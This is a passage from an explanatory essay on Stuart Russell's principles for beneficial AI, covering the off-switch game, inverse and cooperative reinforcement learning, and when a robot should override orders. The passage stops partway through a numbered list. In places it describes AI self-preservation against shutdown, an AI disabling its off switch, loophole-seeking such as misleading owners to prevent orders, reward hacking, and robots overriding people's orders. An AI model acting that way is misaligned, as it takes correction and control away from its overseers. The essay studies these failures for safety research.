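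Harriet's answer helps Robbie for the same reason that lunch helped the host who didn't know whether her guest liked mushrooms. The general result is usually credited to the mathematician I. J. Good, who published his proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Hosiasson had anticipated the argument in 1931. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had also anticipated it, in a note later printed as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

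Good's theorem compares choosing now with learning something first. Let f stand for any available action and e for any piece of evidence that might turn up. Then

Σ p(e) × max E[f | e] ≥ max E[f]

The right side is the value of choosing the action that looks best now. The left side is the value of seeing the evidence before choosing, averaged over everything the evidence might be. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has seen the evidence can still choose the action it would have chosen without it. It is larger if the evidence might change which action looks best. For the hotel, the right side is 10 and the left side is 18.

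In Neth's account, the theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, that learning is free, and that the agent is certain to update its probabilities correctly. To be free, learning must cost no money and must not change the agent's options or utilities.

In the off-switch game, Robbie leaves the decision to Harriet, whereas Good's agent receives the evidence and then makes the decision itself. This makes no difference in the hotel example, because Harriet approves exactly when Robbie would book if it knew what she knew. But if her answers were unreliable, Robbie could still have reason to learn about her preferences without having reason to obey her answer.

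Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that Good's theorem may be false, and that its usual summary, "look before you leap", is the wrong advice. They think an agent should make its actions depend on the answer to a question, and gather information only as a means of doing so. Theorem 1 fits this advice well, because by deferring, Robbie makes the booking depend on whether Harriet would be better off with it, whether or not he ever learns her reasons.

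### Harriet and the lightning

A robot can be very uncertain about what people want and still have every reason to protect itself from shutdown. Suppose that while Robbie waits there is a 40 percent chance that lightning will destroy it, and that it books the hotel if it survives. Harriet would also have switched it off 40 percent of the time. But waiting for the lightning is worth only

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

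which is less than the 10 that Robbie gets by booking at once. The same chance of shutdown makes waiting worth 18 with Harriet and 6 with lightning.

Harriet cancels only the bad bookings, which have an average value of −20, so 40 percent of the time she avoids a loss of 20. Lightning strikes good and bad bookings alike. The ones it prevents have an average value of 10, so 40 percent of the time it loses 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a shutdown by a person who judges correctly is correlated with the action being bad, while a random failure is not.

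So whether the robot accepts being switched off depends on how it interprets the off switch. If Robbie's model represented Harriet as a random event, it would calculate 6 for her too and try to avoid her as it would a storm. It could then treat the hotel as worth exactly 10, like a host who can learn nothing more about her guest, and its uncertainty would make no difference. The paper makes the same point about Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical models of an agent acting step by step.

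Russell's second principle therefore doesn't give people control over a machine without the third. The machine has to be uncertain about people's preferences and treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence about them. The coffee robot does neither. Its objective is fixed, so a person's reason for switching it off doesn't change the value it assigns to the coffee, and it treats her, like lightning, only as something that could stop it from fetching the coffee.

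The argument also limits whom the robot will defer to. Robbie would have good reason to carry a surge protector, because a power surge isn't evidence about whether the hotel suits Harriet. It would have a similar reason to resist a thief who tried to switch it off, because the thief's decision doesn't depend on what is good for Harriet. Most owners would want this, but it requires the robot to judge whose decisions are evidence about what is good for its owner. If it wrongly concludes that its owner's decisions aren't, it will resist her too.

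Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an off switch would be useful even if the robot knew the person's preferences exactly, because she might know some fact that it doesn't. For example, Harriet may have heard that builders are tearing up the street outside the hotel. The calculation is the same whether Robbie is unsure about her tastes or about the street, since both affect U. But Robbie has a reason to defer to her better information only because they share a payoff. If Robbie were serving a fixed objective that left out her sleep, news of the builders would give it no reason to cancel.

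### How much uncertainty to build in

If uncertainty makes a robot defer to people, a designer might want to make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine this idea by imagining a designer who builds the robot for customers with varying tastes. The robot gets a noisy reading of what its customer wants, and the designer can make it give that reading more or less weight than the noise warrants.

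Making the robot trust the reading too little strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful to customers, who do best when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss grows more steeply when the robot can choose among more actions. If Robbie ignores most of what it knows about Harriet, it will often propose the wrong hotel, and she can only veto that hotel, not approve a better one that Robbie never proposed. The paper concludes that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

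Under the second principle, the machine is only required to be "initially uncertain" about people's preferences, but it has to be uncertain to the right degree. Only a designer who already has good information about those preferences could know what that degree is.

### What the result takes for granted

Russell is confident that the link between uncertainty and deference will survive in more complicated models. Theorem 1 itself relies on the following premises, some of which the paper states and some of which are built into the game:

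- *The robot and the person share a payoff.* Suppose Robbie also earned a commission for each booking. With the range from −40 to 60, booking at once would beat asking if the commission were worth more than 20 to Robbie.
- *The person judges correctly, and the robot knows it.* Harriet must understand the proposal, foresee its consequences and know what she wants. A second theorem in the paper covers people who make mistakes.
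- *The robot's prior allows for both good and bad outcomes.* If Robbie had ruled out every value below 5, it would see no advantage in asking, even if Harriet in fact hated the hotel. The advantage also shrinks as evidence makes the robot more certain.
- *Asking is free.* Russell says that a robot should bother Harriet less when her time is valuable. In his example, asking is worthwhile as long as it costs her less than 8. For the more confident robot in Neth, the limit is half a unit. Asking must also leave her preferences alone, and Neth points out that the proposal itself might change them.
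- *The robot maximizes expected utility and updates correctly.* This does surprisingly little work in the basic game. If Harriet is never wrong and asking is free, waiting turns out at least as well as acting for every possible value of U, so even an unusually cautious robot should accept it. The premise matters more once her answers can mislead. Neth argues that real machines may not satisfy it.
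- *The person's decision is the robot's only source of information.* Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation.

The last premise is easy to overlook because the model gives the robot nothing else to learn from. Suppose Robbie could work out the hotel's exact value to Harriet from her old travel reviews. It could then book the good hotels and drop the bad ones by itself, which is also worth 18, and if asking her had any drawback, Robbie would do better not to ask. The paper describes a worse possibility, in which a robot disables its off switch, gathers the information it needs, and only then decides whether to go ahead. Its reasons would be consistent with the first principle. Theorem 1 gives the robot a reason to consult Harriet as long as she knows something that it can't find out more easily elsewhere.

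## The third principle: learning preferences from behavior

Under the third principle, a machine can learn about Harriet's preferences from everything she does, including her answer about the hotel. To use that evidence, it needs some assumption about how people's preferences lead to their actions. Russell and his colleagues have mostly assumed that people choose well, with occasional mistakes. The most serious objection to the principle is that a machine can't tell whether such an assumption is right, no matter how much behavior it observes.

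### What counts as behavior

Behavior includes corrections as well as choices and orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) mentions a driver who takes over from a self-driving car because it is going too fast in the snow. The car can learn something from this about how she weighs speed against safety, which it could use on the next icy road.

According to the summary *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, Russell said that machines should use written records and people's general behavior rather than relying only on what some people say, because those people may be mistaken or acting in bad faith. Even honest statements are imperfect evidence. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) lists influences on the preferences people report, including their emotions, the question's wording,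 the order of the options and group opinion.

A machine can learn about human preferences even when nobody is around. In his 2019 slides for the Future of Life Institute, Russell observes that the current state of the world is roughly what people have produced by acting on their preferences. If a vase has stood for years on a narrow hall table, people have presumably taken care not to knock it over, so a robot that has never met them should go around it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he reports the related result that a robot will generally avoid changing a feature of the world if it doesn't know what that feature is worth.

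### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses reinforcement learning by starting with behavior and looking for the reward that would explain it. Russell proposed the idea in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Russell and Ng wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to obtain a reward function that would let a machine act successfully.

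A machine that only copies what people do fails when circumstances change. If a robot had memorized Alice's steps to the coffee machine, it would walk into a chair that had been moved into its path overnight. A robot that had inferred she wanted coffee could plan a way around the chair, and might find a shorter route than hers.

Learning preferences from behavior is difficult because many rewards fit the same behavior. Suppose Alice always works in the quietest room in the building, which is also the warmest. She may care about the quiet or the warmth, and a machine can find out which by seeing where she goes when the heating fails. But it can never learn the scale of her rewards from her behavior, because doubling them all leaves the same behavior best. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the machine serves only her.

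A reward of zero for everything also fits the observed behavior, because then no behavior is better than any other. Ng and Russell avoided such answers by choosing the reward under which the observed behavior beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most researchers have since switched to a model that gives every choice a probability.

### Noisily rational choices

A noisily rational person usually picks the better option but sometimes picks a worse one, and makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. As Milli and colleagues write the model, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(utility/β). Dividing by the total over all the options makes the probabilities add up to one:

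P(choice) = exp(U(choice)/β) / Σ exp(U(option)/β)

Here β measures how noisy the person's choices are and is unrelated to the β in the games with several people. As β approaches zero, the person always picks the best option, and as it grows very large, the person picks at random.

Suppose Alice books a library room every week through a robot that is considering two hypotheses, each with a prior of 50 percent. Either she values a quiet room at 2 and a noisy one at 0, or she is indifferent. With β = 1, an Alice who prefers quiet picks the quiet room with probability

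e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88

A robot initially assigns equal probability to Alice preferring quiet rooms and to her being indifferent. If she prefers quiet, she books the quiet room 88 percent of the time, and if she is indifferent, she books it half the time. When Alice books the quiet room, the robot multiplies each prior by the probability of that booking, which gives 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for preferring quiet and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for indifference. The probability that she prefers quiet is now 0.44 / 0.69, or about 64 percent. After three quiet bookings in a row, it is 0.88³ / (0.88³ + 0.5³), or about 85 percent.

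A single noisy booking would have lowered the probability that Alice prefers quiet from 50 to 19 percent. This is a bigger change than a quiet booking makes, because someone who prefers quiet seldom books a noisy room. The size of the difference depends on β. If the robot assumed that Alice never makes mistakes, one noisy booking would rule out a preference for quiet, while one quiet booking would raise its probability only to 67 percent. If the robot assumed that she books at random, it would learn nothing from either booking.

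Alice's mistakes also help the robot learn how strongly she prefers the quiet room. If she never made any, she would book it every week whether it was worth 2 to her or only 0.1, so the robot could learn what she likes but not how much. With β = 1, she books it 88 percent of the time if it is worth 2 and 52 percent if it is worth 0.1. But the formula contains only the ratio of utility to β, so an Alice who values quiet at 4 and makes more random choices, with β = 2, behaves exactly like one who values it at 2 with β = 1. To measure how strongly she feels, the robot needs to know β from another source.

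### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) identifies two flaws in having a robot watch a person, infer their reward and then pursue it. The obvious one is that the robot might come to want coffee for itself instead of fetching it for the person, but the first principle already removes this flaw.

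The other flaw is that standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person is simply getting on with the task. Someone making coffee as efficiently as possible won't stop to show the robot where the spare beans are, and the robot can't ask what a button does. So Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the person a player in a game with the robot. It is the simplest assistance game, and it works as follows:

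- Chance picks a starting situation and a number or set of numbers, θ, that describes the person's preferences.
- The person sees θ. The robot knows only how likely each value is.
- At every step both see the current situation, and each chooses an action. They also see each other's actions.
- The reward depends on the situation, both actions and θ, and it counts equally for both players. Later rewards may count for less.

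The person teaches and the robot learns because a better-informed robot will earn more reward for her. Neither player has a separate goal of teaching or learning.

An example from the paper shows why a person may do best by acting against her own immediate interest. A paperclip is worth θ to Harriet and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. Robbie initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. Harriet goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

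Suppose θ is 0.49, so that Harriet slightly prefers staples. If she ignored Robbie, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one paperclip and one staple, worth 1. But Robbie would then conclude that θ was somewhere below one half and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but Robbie concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

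The same arithmetic shows when Harriet gains by teaching Robbie. One of each, followed by Robbie's 50 of each, is worth 51 in total whatever θ is. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 × (1 − θ), which is less than 51 once θ exceeds 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, two paperclips are the better choice once θ exceeds 51/92, or about 0.55, so Harriet should make one of each when θ is between these values. If she ignored Robbie, she would have a reason to make one of each only if θ were exactly one half. In his essay, Russell describes such patterns as conventions for communicating preferences that emerge from the game.

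Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching in a simulation. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid whose squares had different rewards, and afterwards the robot had to collect rewards by itself from a random starting square. In one condition, the person went straight to the best square and stayed there. In the other, an algorithm chose a path that balanced collecting reward against teaching the robot. In the illustrated example, this path visited both of the grid's high-reward areas, while the direct path taught the robot little beyond the location of the best square.

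The researchers drew 500 sets of preferences and tested both kinds of path on each, using rewards that depended on either 3 or 10 features of the grid. Teaching did better on all three measures, including how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the true preferences (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for each). The advantage was very consistent across the simulated cases, but it is weaker evidence about real users because the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned.

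A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot expected the person to be. The robot did best with an intermediate setting. It learns nothing if it expects random behavior, and if it expects perfect behavior, it can't tell apart the many rewards that make the same path best.

Solving the game for both players together is hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the robot needs to track only its current probabilities for θ, not everything that has happened, but the calculation was still feasible only for small problems. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially by using the fact that the person knows her own preferences. Its method also does not require her to act rationally. In the larger problems solved this way, the person taught the robot, and the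 robot served her better by recognizing her actions as teaching.

These solutions assume that Harriet and Robbie both follow their assigned strategies, but nobody can program Harriet, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. If Robbie mistakes a lesson for an ordinary choice, or an ordinary choice for a lesson, it will draw the wrong conclusion about her preferences.

### Opposite preferences behind the same behavior

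Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a robot that has watched Alice book quiet rooms all year can justifiably conclude that she likes quiet only if it assumes something about how rational she is. They divide an explanation of behavior into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and contains all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. The robot sees only the behavior that the two produce together.

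For any behavior and any reward, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behavior. Alice's bookings therefore have explanations like these:

| What Alice wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Quiet, mostly | Sensibly, with some lapses |
| Nothing at all | She does what she does regardless |
| To perform exactly the actions she performs | She always takes the most rewarding next action |
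| To avoid exactly the actions she performs | She always takes the least rewarding next action |
| Noise | With the sensible planner turned upside down, so that she reliably gets what she wants least |

Watching Alice in more situations doesn't help the robot choose among the five explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that it knows what she would do in every possible situation, and all five still predict her behavior perfectly. They also cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that whatever a machine does in this state of ignorance, there is some reward by which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

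Results of this kind usually have a standard remedy, which is to prefer simpler explanations. This principle is known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that the remedy fails here:

1. Any explanation can be run to produce Alice's behavior, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behavior itself.
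2. The three strange explanations in the middle of the table need only a few lines of code on top of a description of her behavior. They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines. "Alice wants noise and reliably fails to get it" is thus about as simple as "Alice wants quiet and usually gets it".
4. The sensible explanation is probably much more complex than the strange ones, because it has to state exactly how Alice is biased.

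Armstrong and Mindermann present step 4 as a conjecture. They point to an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of these people would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures and with how a question is phrased. These are good reasons to expect complexity, but they don't prove it.

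Step 3 does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible explanation were the simplest of all, its mirror image would be only slightly longer. The argument does depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting running time as well as length, and say this doesn't make the remedy work.

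Their poker example makes the mirror image more plausible. A woman holds cards that only one other hand can beat. Her opponent has been betting confidently, and she calls. Two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand could explain her call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will.

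People would settle the question by watching what she does when she knows his cards. They judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. The two researchers call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) mentions a 2009 proposal for what one of them might be: people interpret each other's actions by working backwards from a model of rational action.

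This counts against a strong reading of the third principle. In slides from a Future of Life Institute conference (2017), Russell called behavior only the "best source" of information about human values, but two years later it became the "ultimate source". Even if all the data come from behavior, a designer has to supply the rule for interpreting them. This may not defeat the principle, since hardly anyone would object to a rule that excludes an Alice who longs for noise and never gets it. It is harder to choose among explanations that all seem sensible, and for that the rule has to describe how people actually go wrong.

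### Learning how people go wrong

The noisily rational model assumes that people are more likely to choose the options they prefer. This rules out someone who reliably chooses what they least want, but the model also treats every mistake as random. Suppose Alice prefers quiet but always books whatever room is at the top of the list, which happens to be noisy. After three bookings, the robot in the earlier example puts the probability that she prefers quiet at about 1 percent. It has mistaken her habit for a preference, and more bookings like these will make it more confident in that error.

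Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. A machine that ignored the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take, could not tell that she meant to finish earlier. A machine that corrected for the wrong bias, by deciding that she overvalued short-term pleasures, might infer that she enjoys writing all night and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

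Shah and colleagues tried to have a machine learn the planner from data along with the reward. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the machine knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational.

They tested this on simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds. Some were perfectly rational, some shortsighted, and some over- or underconfident about where their next move would take them. Others gave in to temptation, like people who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but take the $100 when the day comes. A further version of each type made random mistakes as well. The score was the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the rewards the machine had inferred:

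| What the machine assumed about the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Nothing fixed; it learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Close to rational; it then adjusted the planner to the data | 86.4% |
| Nothing; it learned planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row is roughly what Armstrong and Mindermann would predict. A machine that makes no assumptions about the planner fits the behavior but learns almost nothing about what the demonstrator wants. The experiment supports their result, but it also suggests that fairly weak assumptions are enough to avoid the problem, at least in grid worlds.

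Learning the planner made the results less accurate, because the neural network that represented it planned only approximately. With a perfectly rational demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1 percent and the learned ones about 87. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, but their full results are more mixed. The exact planner scored at least 87 percent with every biased demonstrator that made no random mistakes, but under 9 percent with an unbiased one that did make them, and it averaged only 71.9 percent. In these tests, ignoring random mistakes did far more damage than ignoring bias. Shah and colleagues point out that real people probably have different biases in different tasks, which may make them harder to learn from than any of these demonstrators.

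### People who are still learning, and people who are wrong about the facts

A person's bias can sometimes help an observer learn their preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone standing near a hole with two rewards within reach. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behavior doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. But an observer can infer the preference from this choice only if they know the person is an optimist.

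People may also not yet know what they like. Someone new to a film service may watch thrillers, comedies and westerns before discovering that they enjoy thrillers the most, and a machine that assumed the early choices reflected settled tastes would misjudge what the person likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Russell, studies what a machine can infer about such a person when it sees only their choices and not how much they enjoyed them.

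How much a machine can learn from a person's choices depends on how the person learns. Suppose first that the person's choices improve until their average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, is close to zero. A machine can then find the best option by copying the person's latest choice. If f is the most the person loses in total while learning, the machine loses at most f + 1. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much better the best option is than the rest, because once someone has settled on thrillers, their choices no longer show how much less they like comedies.

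If the person instead becomes noisily rational about preferences they are gradually discovering, a machine can recover the values from how often they choose each option. The machine has to know β and the sum of the values, and the person's estimates must settle quickly enough. As in the library, the machine can infer the strength of the preference because the person keeps making mistakes.

Mistaken beliefs add another unknown. Alice may book the noisy room because she thinks it is the quiet one. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports that some researchers have tried to infer people's beliefs and preferences together. Inferring both makes the model more realistic, but each new unknown gives the machine another way to explain the same booking.

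*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether a machine can identify a user's bias from behavior. Watching alone may not be enough, because a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled one. The alternative is to change what the user sees and observe the result. The library robot could put the quiet room at the top of Alice's list. If she then booked it, the robot would know that she takes whatever comes first. It still wouldn't know whether she does so because she doesn't mind noise or because she never reads the rest of the list. It could ask her, but to learn from her answer it would have to assume that she knows what she prefers and says so honestly.

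## Why not simply command the machine to obey

Russell argues against simply making machines obey people, as Asimov's Second Law requires, though this may seem safer than having them infer preferences from behavior, which is hard. He thinks a machine that followed such a rule to the letter would serve people badly, and that a capable machine with other aims would find ways around it.

### What an order leaves out

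People who give a command leave out much of what they take for granted. In Scientific American, Russell imagines a household robot that is told to make dinner and cooks the cat, not realizing that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. The owner could forbid this in advance, but she would also have to anticipate every similar case, such as the goldfish or the neighbor's rabbit. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's view that nobody can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what the right ones are.

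Few people would dispute that orders are incomplete. Waiters take incomplete orders all day without disaster because they know what customers take for granted. The incompleteness of orders therefore shows that an obedient machine needs to know a good deal about people's preferences, but it does not yet show that the machine should ever disobey.

A story in *Human Compatible* shows how literal compliance can defeat the purpose of an order. Harriet stops at a desert gas station and sends her robot, Robbie, for coffee. The station has none, so Robbie sets off at three miles an hour for the nearest town, two hundred miles away. Harriet drinks the station owner's iced tea and cola until Robbie returns ten days later with the dried-up remains of a cup of coffee.

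Russell blames the traditional practice of making an order the robot's goal. Any sequence of actions that ends with Harriet having coffee then counts as a solution, and the robot ranks the solutions by, say, time, distance and cost. The ranking doesn't help here, because the town may be the nearest place with coffee. The goal doesn't specify when coffee stops being worth fetching.

Harriet can call an obedient Robbie back if he is slow and within earshot, but this works less well when the damage is quick or she doesn't notice it. A rule of obedience also assumes that everyone who gives an order means it. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual mode. The car shouldn't comply, so the rule would need an exception for children, and another for adults who press the wrong button by accident.

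### The loophole principle

To stop a robot from disabling its off switch so that it can fetch coffee, the logician Moshe Vardi proposed simply telling it to fetch the coffee *without* disabling the switch. Russell replies that the robot could leave the switch working but keep people from reaching it, by digging a moat around it and filling the moat with piranhas, or by zapping anybody who came near.

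Russell's loophole principle holds that if a machine is intelligent enough and has an incentive to bring about some result, people generally can't write prohibitions that will prevent that result or an equivalent one. Governments have tried for thousands of years to write tax laws without loopholes, and have failed. Russell says the best solution would be for taxpayers to want to pay and, likewise, for machines to want to defer to people.

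Russell states the principle for prohibitions, but it also applies to a command to obey. Suppose a robot has a goal of its own and a rule that it must carry out whatever Harriet orders. Because the rule applies only after she gives an order, the robot can follow it and still pursue its goal by preventing inconvenient orders, for example by misleading her about what it is doing or staying out of earshot. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) lists a similar claim among the premises of an argument that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The premise is that restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent fail by default, because the agent can manage the people around it or do something they didn't foresee.

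The evidence for the principle comes mostly from human law. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a corporation is supposed to maximize profit within the law, but may hire a large team of lawyers to avoid tax legally or even try to influence the law itself. Researchers call the equivalent behavior in AI systems reward hacking or specification gaming, and the paper describes it as commonplace.

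*Can we rely on law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a study in which a fairly small language model rediscovered 61.25 percent of a set of legal loopholes without being prompted to. When the researchers patched the rules, the model refined its loopholes to get around the wording of the patches. The model may have read about some of the original loopholes during training, so its success against the patches is better evidence for Russell's argument than the rediscoveries are. However, the post is only a second-hand account, and finding a gap in a text is easier than exploiting it while people are watching.

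The comparison with tax law also counts against Russell to some extent. Governments collect a lot of tax under laws full of loopholes, because they can audit and punish, and because taxpayers aren't vastly cleverer than tax inspectors. His principle concerns machines that are "sufficiently intelligent", but he doesn't say how intelligent. Below that level, a well-enforced rule may be good enough.

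The loophole principle also applies only to a machine whose objective favors something the rule forbids, so Russell would change the objective. But designers have to specify that too, and a machine pursuing a mistaken version of human preferences would have the same incentive to look for gaps. The principle is therefore a good argument against using rules to contain a bad objective, but it doesn't show that designers can supply a good one.

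### An order for coffee as evidence

The third principle treats an order as evidence of what the person prefers. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) lists commands and requests as such evidence, alongside choices, inaction, permissions, artifacts and social structures. The machine then has to work out which preferences a particular order indicates.

Russell discusses a proposal that "Fetch me a cup of coffee" means Harriet prefers coffee to no coffee, all else being equal. A robot with no other information about her could then safely bring coffee whenever doing so changed nothing else. But coffee usually costs money, and this reading doesn't specify how she weighs the two.

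But Robbie can learn more from Harriet's order than its literal content. It would make no sense for her to ask for coffee if she thought there was none nearby or that it was far too expensive, so Robbie can infer that she believes coffee is available at a price she would pay. Russell credits this kind of reasoning to the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed maxims for working out what speakers mean beyond what they say.

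For example, suppose Robbie thinks that a coffee could be worth anything from $0 to $10 to Harriet, with every value equally likely, and that she expects to pay about $4. Before she orders, the average value is $5. Her order rules out values below $4, which raises the average to $7. If the shop charges $5, buying the coffee should leave her $2 better off on average, so Robbie can go ahead. If the shop charges $8, buying it should leave her $1 worse off on average. But there is still a one in three chance that she values the coffee at more than $8, so Robbie should tell her the price and let her decide. An obedient robot would buy the coffee at any price without asking.

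Harriet may also be mistaken about the facts. Perhaps she needs perking up and asks for coffee only because she thinks the gas station sells it. A robot that understood this could offer her tea or cola, which might suit her equally well. Russell doubts that scripts written in advance could cover more than a few common cases. The robot has to work out what each order means from what it knows about her and the situation, and it can get this wrong.

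### How an inferring robot compares with an obedient one

Milli and colleagues, including Russell, worked out what a person gains or loses when a robot treats orders as evidence of what she wants. In their model, the person orders an action at each step, and the robot takes that action or a different one. As in an assistance game, the two share a reward that only the person knows at first. The robot has to learn it from her orders, some of which may be bad.

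Each action has features, written φ. If the actions are serving different drinks, the features might be price, temperature and caffeine. The person's preferences are a list of weights, θ, one for each feature, and the reward for an action is the weighted sum:

R(action) = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₙφₙ

The blindly obedient robot always follows the latest order. The inferring robot uses all the orders so far to estimate the weights, then takes the action with the highest estimated reward. For most of the paper, each round brings a new set of options that doesn't depend on earlier rounds, so the robot doesn't need to consider how its actions affect later choices.

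Milli and colleagues compare the robots on two measures:

- *obedience*: the probability that the robot carries out the order
- *autonomy advantage*: the expected reward from the robot's own choice, minus the expected reward from following the order

When the robot's model of the person is correct, its best strategy is to use the average weights under its posterior. With this strategy, its autonomy advantage is never negative, because the ordered action is always among its options and it departs from the order only if the evidence, including the order itself, makes another action look better. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of exactly zero, so any gain has to come from orders the robot disobeys.

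Suppose Harriet orders coffee or tea every morning. Robbie knows that one drink is worth 2 more to her than the other, but at first considers each equally likely to be the better one. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she orders the better drink 88 percent of the time. If Robbie always obeys, she gets an average value of 1.76 per morning, counting the worse drink as zero.

Robbie follows her first order because it has no other evidence of what she prefers. If she orders coffee on the first two mornings and tea on the third, Robbie still calculates an 88 percent probability that she prefers coffee, so it brings coffee. In the long run, it brings the better drink every morning. That is worth 2 per morning, which is 0.24 more than Robbie would achieve by obeying every order.

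The gain is larger for a less rational person. With β = 2, Harriet orders the better drink only 73 percent of the time, so obedience earns 1.46 per morning and Robbie eventually earns 0.54 more. Reaching that gain takes longer because each order is weaker evidence of what she prefers. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations.

The inferring robot and the obedient one behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational. If she never gives a bad order, the robot can discard every set of weights under which any of her orders, including today's, would not have been best. Today's order is the best action under all the weights that remain, so it is also best on average and the robot follows it. If she does sometimes give bad orders, a robot with the right model eventually learns her weights well enough to recognize a bad order and override it, which serves her better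 than obeying.

### Obedience falls as the robot learns

The main simulation gave the robot ten possible actions in each round and ten features. Milli and colleagues drew the weights and features from normal distributions and set β to 2. To save computation, their robot used the *maximum likelihood* estimate, the weights that make the person's orders most probable, instead of averaging over the posterior.

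This robot earned more than a blindly obedient one and eventually gained the most that correcting the person's mistakes could yield. Meanwhile, its obedience fell until it followed an order only when that order was the best one. A designer should expect this decline if the robot learns successfully, but to the person it looks as if the machine is listening to her less and less.

The maximum likelihood robot is at least as obedient to the first order as any other inferring robot. The weights that best explain a single order are ones that make it the right order, so the robot carries it out if any possible weights would make that action best. A robot that averages over its posterior may override even the first order if its prior strongly favors a different action.

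The maximum likelihood robot also copes better with a wrong assumption about how rational the person is. As with Alice's room bookings, only the ratio of the weights to β affects the orders, so a mistaken β makes the robot scale all its estimated weights by the same factor, and the same action still ranks highest. The posterior average lacks this protection because β affects how much the orders count relative to the prior. Milli and colleagues conclude that the strategy that is best in theory may not be the best one to build.

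### When the robot's model leaves something out

Overriding a person's order helps her only if the robot's model of her preferences is right. Milli and colleagues consider it almost certain that models of anything as complicated as human preferences will be wrong. They write that the "autonomy advantage" of a robot that can disobey can then become "the rebellion regret".

Suppose Robbie books hotels for Harriet and its model of her preferences contains only price. In that model she can prefer cheaper hotels or more expensive ones. Three hotels are available, and she orders the mid-priced one because it is quiet. The model can only rank the cheapest or the most expensive hotel first, so Robbie treats her order as a mistake and books a different hotel. It would do the same however often she repeated the order.

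In the simulations, a robot whose model omitted features that the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and it could earn less than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, because the extra features gave it more ways to make sense of an order. It still did better than a blindly obedient robot and eventually reached the maximum advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers who aren't sure which features matter to include too many.

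They also propose an initial period of obedience, during which the robot tests its own model:

1. The robot follows every order for a fixed number of rounds, ten in the simulation.
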